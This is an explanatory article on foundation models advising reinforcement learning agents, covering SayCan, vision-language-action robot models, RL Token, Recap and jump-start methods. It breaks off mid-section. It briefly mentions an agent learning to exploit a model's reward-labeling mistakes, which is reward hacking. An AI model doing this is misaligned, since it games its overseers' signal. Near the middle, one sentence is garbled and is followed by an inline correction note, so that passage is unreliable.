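# Foundation Models as Advisers to Reinforcement Learning Agents: Broad Pretrained Knowledge and Unverified Advice

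## Reinforcement learning, foundation models and unverified advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. It has produced programs that beat people at board games and Atari video games, but most of those agents started with no knowledge, which made learning slow. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives seven days of play on a graphics processor as the time needed to master one Atari game, although the web is full of articles and videos on how to play it. A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers pretrain on broad data such as web text and images, so its training data includes much of that material. The model could therefore advise the agent, but its advice may be wrong, and usually nobody can check it beforehand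 in every state where the agent will rely on it.

### The learning problem

Researchers usually describe a task for such an agent as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

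The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy, written π. One run through the task is an episode τ, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Learning means finding a policy with the highest possible expected return. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.91 at the start if it comes on the tenth action and 0.37 if it comes on the hundredth.

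Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come, either from a state (V) or from taking a particular action in a state (Q). The best possible Q satisfies an equation that ties each step to the next:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The agent keeps correcting its estimates until the two sides of the equation agree, so the effect of a reward on these estimates spreads backwards from the step where it arrived.

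An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never find out whether its estimates were wrong. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Random actions are harmless in a video game, but a robot arm that moves at random could injure a person working next to it.

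### A key, a door and ten choices

For example, a small grid might contain an agent, a key and a locked door. The agent has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens the door if the agent holds the key. Suppose the agent must make ten correct choices in a row to open the door, exactly one of the six actions is correct each time, and any mistake ends the attempt. The only reward is 1 for opening the door.

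An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in about 60 million attempts (6¹⁰). Every reward is zero until the first success, so failed attempts don't help the agent tell good actions from bad ones.

If an adviser has a 90% chance of being right at each of the ten steps, an agent that follows it blindly succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That is about twenty million times better than chance, but the agent still fails in roughly two attempts out of three. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a theoretical study of robot models, similarly concludes that small local errors become global failures over long horizons.

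The 35% figure depends on the assumption that errors are independent. An adviser may instead give the same wrong answer in the same state every time. If it is right at nine of the ten choices and always wrong at the other, an agent that always follows the advice never opens the door. If the agent takes a random action one time in ten and follows the advice otherwise, it gets each well-advised choice right with probability 0.917 and the badly advised one with probability 0.017, so it succeeds about once in 130 attempts. That is slow but feasible, and after the first success the agent has a reward to learn from.

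The example is a simplified version of DoorKey, a task in the widely used MiniGrid collection of gridworlds. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes the task as picking up a key, opening a locked door and travelling to a goal behind it. The example has six actions because one of MiniGrid's seven does nothing in the version used in *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021). In the real grid, an agent that takes a wrong turn can turn back. The task is still hard because, as *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out, picking up the key has an effect in very few states and opening the door has an effect in only one.

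Advice written as a program can also repeat the same error indefinitely. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write programs of if-then rules to advise an agent on MiniGrid tasks. Some of the programs walked the agent in circles or alternated between the same few actions. In the paper's condensed program for a task called Unlock, the rule "if a locked door is ahead, toggle it" comes before the rule for picking up the key and doesn't check whether the agent is holding one. Read literally, the program would make an agent that reached the door before the key toggle the door forever, unless a random step moved it away.

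### From expert teachers to foundation models

Giving advice to reinforcement learners is much older than language models. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch a learner and write suggestions in a simple programming language. Their system inserted the suggestions into the network that estimated the value of the learner's actions, and further learning refined them.

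The field takes its vocabulary from *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013). The teacher was a reinforcement learning agent that had already mastered the task and could suggest an action to a student only a fixed number of times. The student took the suggested action, observed the result and updated its Q estimates as usual, as if it had found the action through lucky exploration. This required only a shared set of actions, so the teacher and student could differ in almost everything else. Their earlier abstract, *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, gave the example of a factory robot teaching a new robot from another manufacturer.

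How much the advice helped depended on when the teacher gave it. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played episode. Giving it all in the student's first 1,000 states helped some students and did little for others. It worked better to save advice for states where the choice of action mattered, which Torrey and Taylor measured as the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values in that state. Giving it in those states only when the student was about to make a mistake worked better still. Weak teachers could also help strong students. Teachers with a cruder view of the game scored about 2,600 points an episode, but they sped up learning for students whose richer view let them eventually reach 3,800.

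These results are encouraging, but they depend on the teacher's track record. Torrey and Taylor note that work with human teachers has to compensate for human error, which was not an important issue in their own work. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which formally defined the teaching task, assumes that the student always follows advice. That assumption is reasonable when the teacher has mastered the game. A foundation model, however, may never have played it, and has no Q function for the task with which to identify the states that matter.

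The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which used it for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The paper added that the characteristics of these models were "in general poorly understood". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says that "broad" is hard to define precisely, but offers the rough test that the data should cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A crawl of the web would therefore qualify, unlike a set of weather records.

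Three kinds of foundation model matter for advising an agent. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and outputs text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images. Some VLMs answer in words, while others, such as CLIP, output a score for how well an image matches a caption. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In the key-and-door task, somebody would have to describe the grid in words before an LLM could advise on it, whereas a VLM could work from a picture. Describing the grid can introduce errors. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) note in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* that turning sensor readings into text loses information needed for precise control.

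In 2023, Yang and colleagues brought together research on foundation models and research on sequential decision-making. They observed that the two fields had developed largely separately, with foundation models trained on huge datasets but little interaction, and decision-making agents trained through constant interaction but with little prior knowledge. In 2025, Schoepp and colleagues proposed foundation models as "virtual oracles" that could take over the human teacher's job. They argued that the advice need not be perfect, since even occasionally correct advice shortens exploration. The arithmetic above supports their argument, provided the agent is free to depart from the advice.

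### Where a model can enter the loop

Schoepp and colleagues sort existing methods by whether the foundation model serves as agent, planner or source of reward, and mention world models among the approaches that fit none of these categories. A foundation model can also give occasional hints, which brings the number of roles it can play in reinforcement learning to five.

| Role | What the model supplies in the key-and-door task | What an error does |
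|---|---|---|
| Actor | The next action, such as "turn left" | The agent makes a wrong move at once |
| Planner | A subgoal, such as "get the key first" | The agent works towards something useless or impossible |
| Judge of reward | A label: the door is open, or it is not | The agent learns to repeat a failure |
| Predictor of outcomes | A forecast of the grid after "toggle" | The agent practises in a world that does not exist |
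| Source of hints | A suggestion that the agent may ignore | The agent wastes some exploration |

Real systems combine these approaches. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes robots that first learn a policy by imitation and then improve it by reinforcement learning. It also covers language models that write reward function code and learned world models in which a robot can practise. In computer security, *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a defending agent that consults an LLM only occasionally. The system stores the advice for each machine on the network. The advice expires after a fixed number of training batches, and the system then falls back on weak default settings.

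How long a mistake lasts depends on the foundation model's role. A wrong action lasts one step, unless it is irreversible, but a wrong reward label shapes the policy, and its effect remains after the model is no longer in use. An agent may even learn to seek out the model's labeling mistakes, a form of reward hacking.

"Advice" therefore needs a wider meaning than Torrey and Taylor gave it. Here it covers any model output that changes what the agent does or learns, whether an action, a subgoal, a reward label or a predicted outcome.

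### What makes advice unverified

Advice is unverified when nobody has shown, by proof or adequate testing, that it is right in the states where the agent will use it. Such advice may well be correct, since the term describes only the evidence behind it. Verification is specific to a setting, so the same model can be verified for one grid and unverified for another.

An LLM's advice can sometimes be verified. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) checked LLMs that steer an agent across a frozen lake of sixteen cells, some of which are holes. Their tool turns each state the agent can reach into a prompt, reads an action from the LLM's answer and adds the states that could follow. A program called a model checker then computes the exact probability of an outcome such as falling through the ice. The result holds for that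 LLM with that prompt wording, a fixed random seed and no memory of earlier steps. The method also requires a complete description of how the lake behaves. Exact checking is therefore easiest in small, fully described worlds, where an agent needs advice least because the best policy can be computed directly.

The first obstacle beyond such small worlds is the number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and that a verifier limited to querying the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts ten pieces long.

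A verifier with access to a network's internals can also search for any input in a stated range that leads to a forbidden output. If it proves that none exists, the network is safe on that whole range. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, report that all existing tools of this kind can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model. Even GPT-3, an old model, has 175 billion parameters. Corsi, Kim and Fox therefore split their robot's policy in two and verify only a small final module with two layers of 32 units each.

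The harder obstacle, to my mind's eye of any engineer who has tried it, is saying what the proof should prove.

*(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted; the next paragraph replaces it. In the key-and-door part, the source marker belongs on the title* *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)*, not on "long horizons".)*

Even a verifier that could handle a network of that size would need a formal statement of what to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed formal specification and environment modelling among the five main challenges for verifying learned systems. A rule such as "Never enter a cell with a hole" translates easily into logic, but "Give sensible advice about fetching the key" does not. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that safety often depends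 on how perception, planning and physical execution interact, so a proof about the model alone might not show that the whole system is safe. Pretraining does not supply the missing rules either. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, observes that learning to predict the next token does not build in a robot's joint limits or collision margins.

Some errors also stay hidden until the agent has acted on them. In a longer MiniGrid task, the agent must unlock the door, put down the key and fetch a box from the next room. Kadkol and Wong's best handwritten advice program turns aside before dropping the key so that it doesn't block the box. Otherwise, dropping the key would look correct until the agent tried to reach the box. Testing can catch such errors if the tests include them, but Corsi and colleagues caution that safe behaviour in tests does not guarantee safety.

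### Four views of the model's authority

Researchers disagree about how much authority a pretrained model should have over a reinforcement learning agent. One view is that the model should choose the actions itself, because it already knows much of what the agent would otherwise learn by trial and error. Another is that the model should guide the learning, while the agent's own experience of reward determines its final behaviour. A third is that the model should only judge whether the agent has succeeded, because recognising success is easier than achieving it. A fourth is that the agent can use any kind of advice, provided that something trusted, such as a controller with a proven safety guarantee, limits the damage bad advice can do.

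## The view that the pretrained model should choose the actions

The case for letting a pretrained model choose the actions starts with the inefficiency of training an agent from scratch, which is slow and usually has to be repeated when the task changes. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that decision-making should follow language processing, where one large pretrained model now does work that used to need a separate system for each task. They call a model that does the same for decision-making a "foundation agent", and expect it to replace training from scratch.

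Such an agent would need a single format for states, actions, rewards and the way the world changes, so that a video game and a robot arm could share one model. It would also need a single way of producing decisions in every domain. Language models meet both needs with little extra work, because translating, summarising and answering questions all consist of producing text. Liu and colleagues concede that acting has no such common format. An agent perceives the physical world as low-level detail, and a robot's movements have little in common with a medical decision.

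Their recipe is to gather a huge stock of recorded behaviour and pretrain a model to predict it. In the simplest version the model sees a recording up to some moment and predicts the next action, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log P(aₜ | everything recorded before, sₜ)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the action the recorded agent took, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. A model trained this way copies the recorded agent, including its mistakes. One variant also gives the model the return that followed each recorded action, so that a user can later ask for actions like those that led to high returns. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has since used a closely related method in working robots.

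Liu and colleagues say that once a model has learned to copy recorded actions, it still needs fine-tuning, meaning further training for the task at hand, if most of its recordings show exploration rather than expertise, or if its pretraining aim differs a lot from the aim of the task. Maximising reward is very different from predicting the next recorded action, so this view keeps reinforcement learning as a second stage that improves a model which can already act. The argument rests mostly on an analogy with language, and the evidence for it has to come from systems that act.

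### SayCan: choosing from a menu of skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to use a language model to direct a robot. The system, SayCan, ran on a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Given the prompt "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable advice but useless to a robot that doesn't have one. The model lacks grounding, the link between its output and what is possible in the agent's environment.

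SayCan supplies that link by taking away the model's freedom to write what it likes. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". Each skill comes with a short description, a policy that carries it out and a value function. The LLM doesn't compose a plan. It only gives the probability that each description on the list is the right next step. The value function gives the probability that the skill would succeed from where the robot now stands. It can do so because Ahn and colleagues trained it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and under such a reward the expected return (undiscounted) is simply the chance of success. SayCan multiplies the two:

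score = P(right next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | current state)

The product is the chance that the skill makes progress, assuming a failed skill makes none. Suppose someone tells the robot about the spill while it is in front of an apple and the sponge is out of sight. With made-up numbers, three of the skills might score as follows.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Score |
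|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it followed only the language model, and would pick up the apple if it followed only the value function. "Find a sponge" has the highest product of the two scores, so SayCan selects it. The robot drives to the sponge, SayCan adds "1. find a sponge" to the LLM's prompt, and the scoring starts again. Now "pick up the sponge" might get 0.80 from the LLM and 0.85 from the value function, and win with a product of 0.68. The loop ends when the top-scoring entry is "done".

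Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had also learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of them and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current situation, for example by starting it partway through the job. Overall, the value functions cut planning errors by about half, from 33% to 16%. This is a more modest gain than Ahn and colleagues describe when they write that grounding "nearly doubles the performance" of ungrounded versions.

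Removing the language model reduced performance far more. When the robot's learned policy received the whole instruction directly, it completed none of the 101 tasks. Replacing the original language model, PaLM, with another, FLAN, lowered the completion rate from 74% to 61%, although the robot and its skills stayed the same. For supporters of this view, that may be the paper's most attractive result, because it means a robot can improve whenever somebody else builds a better language model.

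SayCan's LLM has no visual input from the kitchen, and it can only rank skills that have already been trained. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned correctly for all 21 test requests, but the robot successfully carried out only a third of them.

### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the robot's movements itself instead of choosing from a menu. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the idea to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot movements as text tokens, much as a chatbot writes words. RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and produced one to three commands a second. Most newer models have three to seven billion parameters.

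Physical Intelligence's π0.6 is a typical recent model of this kind. A VLM with about four billion parameters converts the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint positions into vectors. It also writes the next sub-task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network, the action expert, then uses the vectors to produce the movement. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they form a plausible motion, a technique called flow matching.

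The model outputs a chunk of 50 actions that covers one second. For a robot with two arms, each action has 14 numbers, so a chunk has 700. The robot carries out only the first part of the chunk, perhaps 20 actions, before it takes new images and plans again. Kadam and Parsa explain that chunks reduce the build-up of small errors. Chunks also let a model that runs a few times a second control a robot that needs dozens of commands a second.

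The model learns most of this by imitation. People steer robots by remote control, and the VLA learns to predict their movements. An earlier model in the same line, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of such data. Physical Intelligence explains why more imitation isn't enough in its announcement of a later model, *π*0.6* (2025). Getting a robot to succeed half the time this way is fairly easy, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. A slightly misplaced gripper creates a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where the robot is more likely to make a bigger mistake. Small errors build up, as they did in the key-and-door example.

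Training a model on recordings of the robot's own attempts doesn't help by itself, because a model that copies its past behaviour also copies its past mistakes. Somebody or something has to mark which behaviour was good, and reinforcement learning adds that information.

### RL Token: practising the hardest few seconds

Training billions of parameters with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and many attempts, and every attempt on a real robot takes time and wears down the robot. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) avoid this by freezing the VLA and training two much smaller networks alongside it.

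These networks need a short summary of what the VLA has extracted from its cameras. Xu and colleagues add an encoder that compresses the VLA's many vectors into one, the RL token, and a decoder that reconstructs the original vectors from it. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction. Since everything has to pass through the token, the encoder learns to keep as much of the VLA's information as will fit. This step uses one to ten hours of human demonstrations of the task, which are also used to fine-tune the VLA. After that, the VLA and the encoder stay fixed.

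The first of the small networks, the critic, learns a Q-value: how likely the next ten actions, a fifth of a second of movement, are to end in success. The second, the actor, chooses those ten actions. It sees the token, the robot's own position and the chunk that the VLA proposes, written ã, and it outputs a chunk a of its own. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the token and the robot's position. The first term rewards the actor for chunks that the critic rates highly. The second penalizes it for straying from the VLA's proposal ã, much as the KL penalty does in other systems, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The actor could simply learn to copy ã, so Xu and colleagues blank out the proposal half the time during training. For three of the four tasks, each network has just two layers of 256 units.

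A person supplies the reward by marking each attempt as a success or a failure, and can also take over the controls. The person also decides when the hard part of the task has begun. The VLA handles the task until then and the small actor takes over, although a final round of training can teach the VLA to signal the handover itself.

Xu and colleagues picked four tasks that each come down to a few seconds of precise contact:

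- driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, where the tip has to line up to within a millimetre and sits ten centimetres from the robot's grip, so that any wobble grows on the way;
- threading a zip tie through its slot;
- plugging an Ethernet cable into a recessed port;
- plugging a charger into a power strip.

Each task takes 30 to 120 seconds, including 5 to 20 seconds for the hard part. The robot made 400 to 1,000 practice attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data. Resets and other overhead took additional time, so collecting five minutes of data on the Ethernet task took about 40 minutes.

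Practice improved reliability most on the screw task, where success rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already fairly reliable on the charger and Ethernet tasks, so practice mainly made it faster, and it did the hard part about three times as fast. (Elsewhere the paper gives a factor of two for Ethernet.) These figures come from trials that started just before the hard part. Success rates were lower when the robot had to do the whole task, because errors in the earlier steps carried over, but practice still raised them on the screw and zip tie tasks, the two that the team tested this way.

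The most interesting result is how the robot moved. In the Ethernet task, the VLA tended to approach the port, back off, adjust and try again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug in with one fluid motion, and if the plug caught, it kept up the pressure and wiggled, which nobody had demonstrated. Half of its attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration. For comparison, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA to imitate the human corrections from the same training runs. This version reached a similar success rate but gained much less speed, as expected from a method that can only copy people.

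The pretrained VLA chooses the actions for most of the task, but in the seconds that decide the outcome, a small network trained on reward makes the final choice, and the VLA's chunk is only a proposal. Xu and colleagues conclude that when practice is fast and reliable enough, pretraining need only provide a good starting point, and reinforcement learning can find the best strategy. That is much less than Liu and colleagues hoped for from a foundation agent.

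### Recap: telling the model which of its actions were good

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), also from Physical Intelligence, has the large model itself choose the actions. Its method, Recap, retrains the whole VLA on the VLA's own experience, using the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected.

The robot attempts a task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. A separate value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Every step costs 1, and failure costs a large fixed amount, so a situation with 100 steps to go has a value of −100. Over a stretch of N steps the advantage is

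A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that has trouble fitting the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have come much earlier, when the robot grasped the handle at a bad angle. Suppose that before the grasp, the value function predicts 100 remaining steps. Ten steps later, after a good grasp, it predicts 80, so the advantage is 100 − 10 − 80 = +10. After a crooked grasp it predicts 130, so the advantage is −40, which identifies the grasp as the mistake although the robot only fails later, at the machine.

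Recap then adds the line "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input if the number exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with these labels. When the robot is deployed, the line is always "Advantage: positive".

A little probability shows why this helps. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | positive) ∝ P(action) × P(positive | action)

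Suppose the model grasps the handle straight 30% of the time and crooked 70% of the time, and 90% of straight grasps earn a positive label but only 10% of crooked ones do. Straight grasps with a positive label then make up 27% of all grasps, and crooked grasps with a positive label make up 7%, so the model grasps straight about 79% of the time when given a positive label as input. If the advantages are correct, the new policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the old one.

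Because the same formula multiplies the model's existing probability for each action, an action that the model never takes stays at zero. Recap on its own therefore can't correct an adviser that always makes the same wrong choice at one step, like the one in the key-and-door example. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little beyond the natural variation in its own behaviour. A person can take the controls to show a correction, and Recap labels every such correction positive, on the assumption that the expert is right.

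The gains are still large. Amin and colleagues compared the final model with one that had the same pretraining and demonstrations but no practice on the task, so the comparison isolates the effect of practice. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which they scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

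Other experiments show how much practice this takes. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised successes per hour by 50% without human corrections. Assembling cardboard boxes needed 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human help in each round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. A stricter test required the shirt to end up with its collar centred and facing up, and started it in a position from which the model often failed without practice. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can remove a specific, known mistake.

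The results from Amin and colleagues are weaker evidence for one general agent that can do anything, because the team fine-tuned a separate specialist for each task before measuring it. People also labelled the attempts, reset the scene and stepped in when things went wrong. Amin (2026) reported the same headline gains at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, but the measurements are still the company's own.

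### The same pattern in language agents

Developers of language agents also train in two stages. A language agent is an LLM that acts by writing commands or tool calls, reading the results and writing again. Pretraining on text gives it a rough ability to do this. Reinforcement learning then improves that ability on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

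In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose two out of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests, and each pass earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Pretraining helps by making the first successes common enough to learn from.

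Physical Intelligence argues that compounding errors are a smaller problem for language models than for robots, because a language model produces a static output. That is fair for a model that answers a single question. But an agent that edits files and runs programs changes what it will read next, so an early bad edit can ruin much later steps. The company's argument for practice therefore applies to language agents too.

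They can also be scored by a test suite, which can check thousands of attempts overnight, whereas Recap and RL Token both relied on a person to say whether the robot had succeeded. But plenty of useful work has no test suite. Nobody has a program that can reliably tell whether a shirt is well folded, for example, so a person or another model has to judge.

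## The view that the model should guide learning and experience should decide

Physical Intelligence's robots first imitated people and then improved by practising. Some researchers go further and treat pretrained knowledge only as a starting point. In their view, the model's advice gets the agent to its first rewards, and the agent should then follow whatever works best in its own experience, even where this contradicts the model.

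### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman. They write that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. New theorems and inventions aren't in that data, because nobody has thought of them yet.

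Human judgement similarly limits what an agent can learn. If an expert scores the agent's plans before anyone has tried them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from somebody who ate the cake, rather than from an expert who read the recipe. The labels in Physical Intelligence's experiments were mostly grounded in this sense, since a person marked each attempt after seeing how it ended. The exception was Recap's rule that every human correction counts as good.

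Silver and Sutton extend the argument to reasoning. An agent that learned to reproduce expert opinion 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" unless it can test its ideas against the world in a similar way.

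Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a system that checks proofs. This is good evidence that practice can take a system well past its human examples, but mathematics is unusually easy to practise because the checker reliably rejects invalid proofs and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier successes of reinforcement learning came in simulators with clear rewards, and that the methods didn't carry over to open-ended problems.

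For such problems, they suggest a reward that adapts to the user. If the goal is "improve my fitness", a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one number, and adjust the combination if the user is unhappy with the results. A little human feedback could then direct a lot of independent learning. They sketch this idea without testing it.

They also concede that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent pursues long-term goals by itself, and that an agent that reasons in non-human ways may be harder to interpret. But its users could correct a bad reward over time, and real-world experiments take long enough to slow self-improvement.

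AlphaProof began with human proofs, so the argument doesn't require an agent to start from nothing. Silver has since taken a more radical position. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of his investors, that his new company wants to build a system that discovers all its knowledge through experience, with no pretraining. Such a system would have no adviser, whereas most roboticists who share Silver and Sutton's belief in learning from experience still use one, but only early in training.

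### Mixing, jump-starting and matching

A temporary teacher's suggestions can affect learning in several ways. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by whether the teacher takes actions itself or only influences training, and by whether its influence lasts.

The simplest way is to let both act. At each step the adviser chooses the action with probability w, and the agent chooses it otherwise:

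P(a | s) = (1 − w) · π(a | s) + w · g(a | s)

Here π is the agent's policy and g is the adviser's. In the key-and-door task, suppose the adviser is right at nine of the ten choices and always wrong at the other. With w at 0.5 and an agent that still acts at random, the pair opens the door about once in 1,500 attempts, compared with once in 60 million for the agent alone. But if w never changes, the adviser causes half of the attempts to fail at the step it gets wrong, even after the agent has learned all ten choices. The adviser also has to remain available after training.

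Jump-starting gives the adviser the whole first part of each attempt instead. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, let a guide act for the first h steps and the agent for the rest:

action at step t comes from g if t ≤ h, and from π if t > h

At first h covers the whole task. Each time the guide and agent together do well enough, h shrinks, so the agent learns the task from the end backwards. With a perfect guide to the key and the door, the agent first has to find only the tenth choice, which takes about six attempts. It then has to find the ninth, and so on. If one success is enough to learn a choice, the whole task takes about 60 attempts.

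Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Without a guide, the practice that an ε-greedy agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a suitable guide it grows only polynomially. The guide may choose many wrong actions, but it has to reach the states that the best policy visits. For some number C, and for every state s at every step,

(how often the best policy visits s) / (how often the guide visits s) ≤ C

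The guarantee weakens as C grows. A guide that is right 90% of the time at each step, with independent errors, reaches the tenth choice in 39% of attempts, so C is about 2.6. A guide that is always wrong at the fifth choice never reaches the sixth, so no value of C is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply. Every attempt would then fail, so h would never shrink below five.

Picking h at random in each attempt barely avoids this deadlock. The agent would sometimes take over before the fifth choice, but it would then have a one in 47,000 chance of guessing six choices in a row correctly. In Uchendu and colleagues' robot experiments, random switching ended up performing about as well as the gradual schedule. They infer that the benefit comes mainly from the states the guide reaches, and less from the order in which the agent practises them.

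Their experiments also show that a poor guide can still help. In a simulated grasping task, a guide that had copied 20 demonstrations succeeded 19% of the time. The agent that trained with it reached 91%, while the same learning algorithm with the same demonstrations but no guide stayed at zero. When the robot had to grasp one particular object, the guide succeeded 5% of the time and the agent 54%. However, a guide that does not move could make learning slower than random exploration. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that each reduction of h starts the agent in unfamiliar states, which can undo what it has learned.

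An adviser can also influence training without ever acting, through an extra term in the loss:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ · ‖a − ã‖²

This is the same penalty as in RL Token, where a is the agent's action and ã is the adviser's suggestion. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used an early version that compared the two policies' action probabilities. Its stated aim was to maximise the agent's own reward, using the teacher only as an aid. *Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) used the squared distance to train an agent with a VLA as its adviser.

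Because the agent does all the acting, it gathers experience in the states its own policy leads to, which can be a large advantage. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) found that, when the aim was to match a teacher, students that acted for themselves needed about a third as many steps as students that learned while the teacher acted.

A wrong suggestion pulls the agent away from the best action while λ is above zero. Suppose the best movement is 10 mm, the adviser suggests 4 mm, and the reinforcement learning loss grows with the squared distance from the best movement. The agent settles on 7 mm if λ is 1 and on about 9.5 mm if λ is 0.1. *Found-RL* (2026), which describes a system for autonomous driving, uses a related term that raises the estimated value of the adviser's action. The paper reports that this term had to decay because it increasingly biased the policy towards the adviser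 and reduced exploration.

Copying can also make a mistake harder to notice. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026), the agent queries a VLM for advice only when it is uncertain. If the agent copies a wrong answer, it becomes more confident in that answer and so less likely to query the VLM again.

### Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting

Moroncelli and colleagues' method, Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting (VLAJS), combines an extra loss with a permanent switch-off. It trains a small, fast controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The controller receives the robot's joint readings and exact object positions from the simulator. The main adviser is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, a VLA that succeeds about 40% of the time by itself.

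In each round of practice, the controller takes every action, and the system queries the VLA at no more than 20% of the steps. The VLA works more slowly than the controller, so the system divides each suggested movement into smaller ones and uses them as targets for the next few steps. The rest of the time, the controller has no target and learns from reward alone.

Where there is a target, the extra loss compares only directions:

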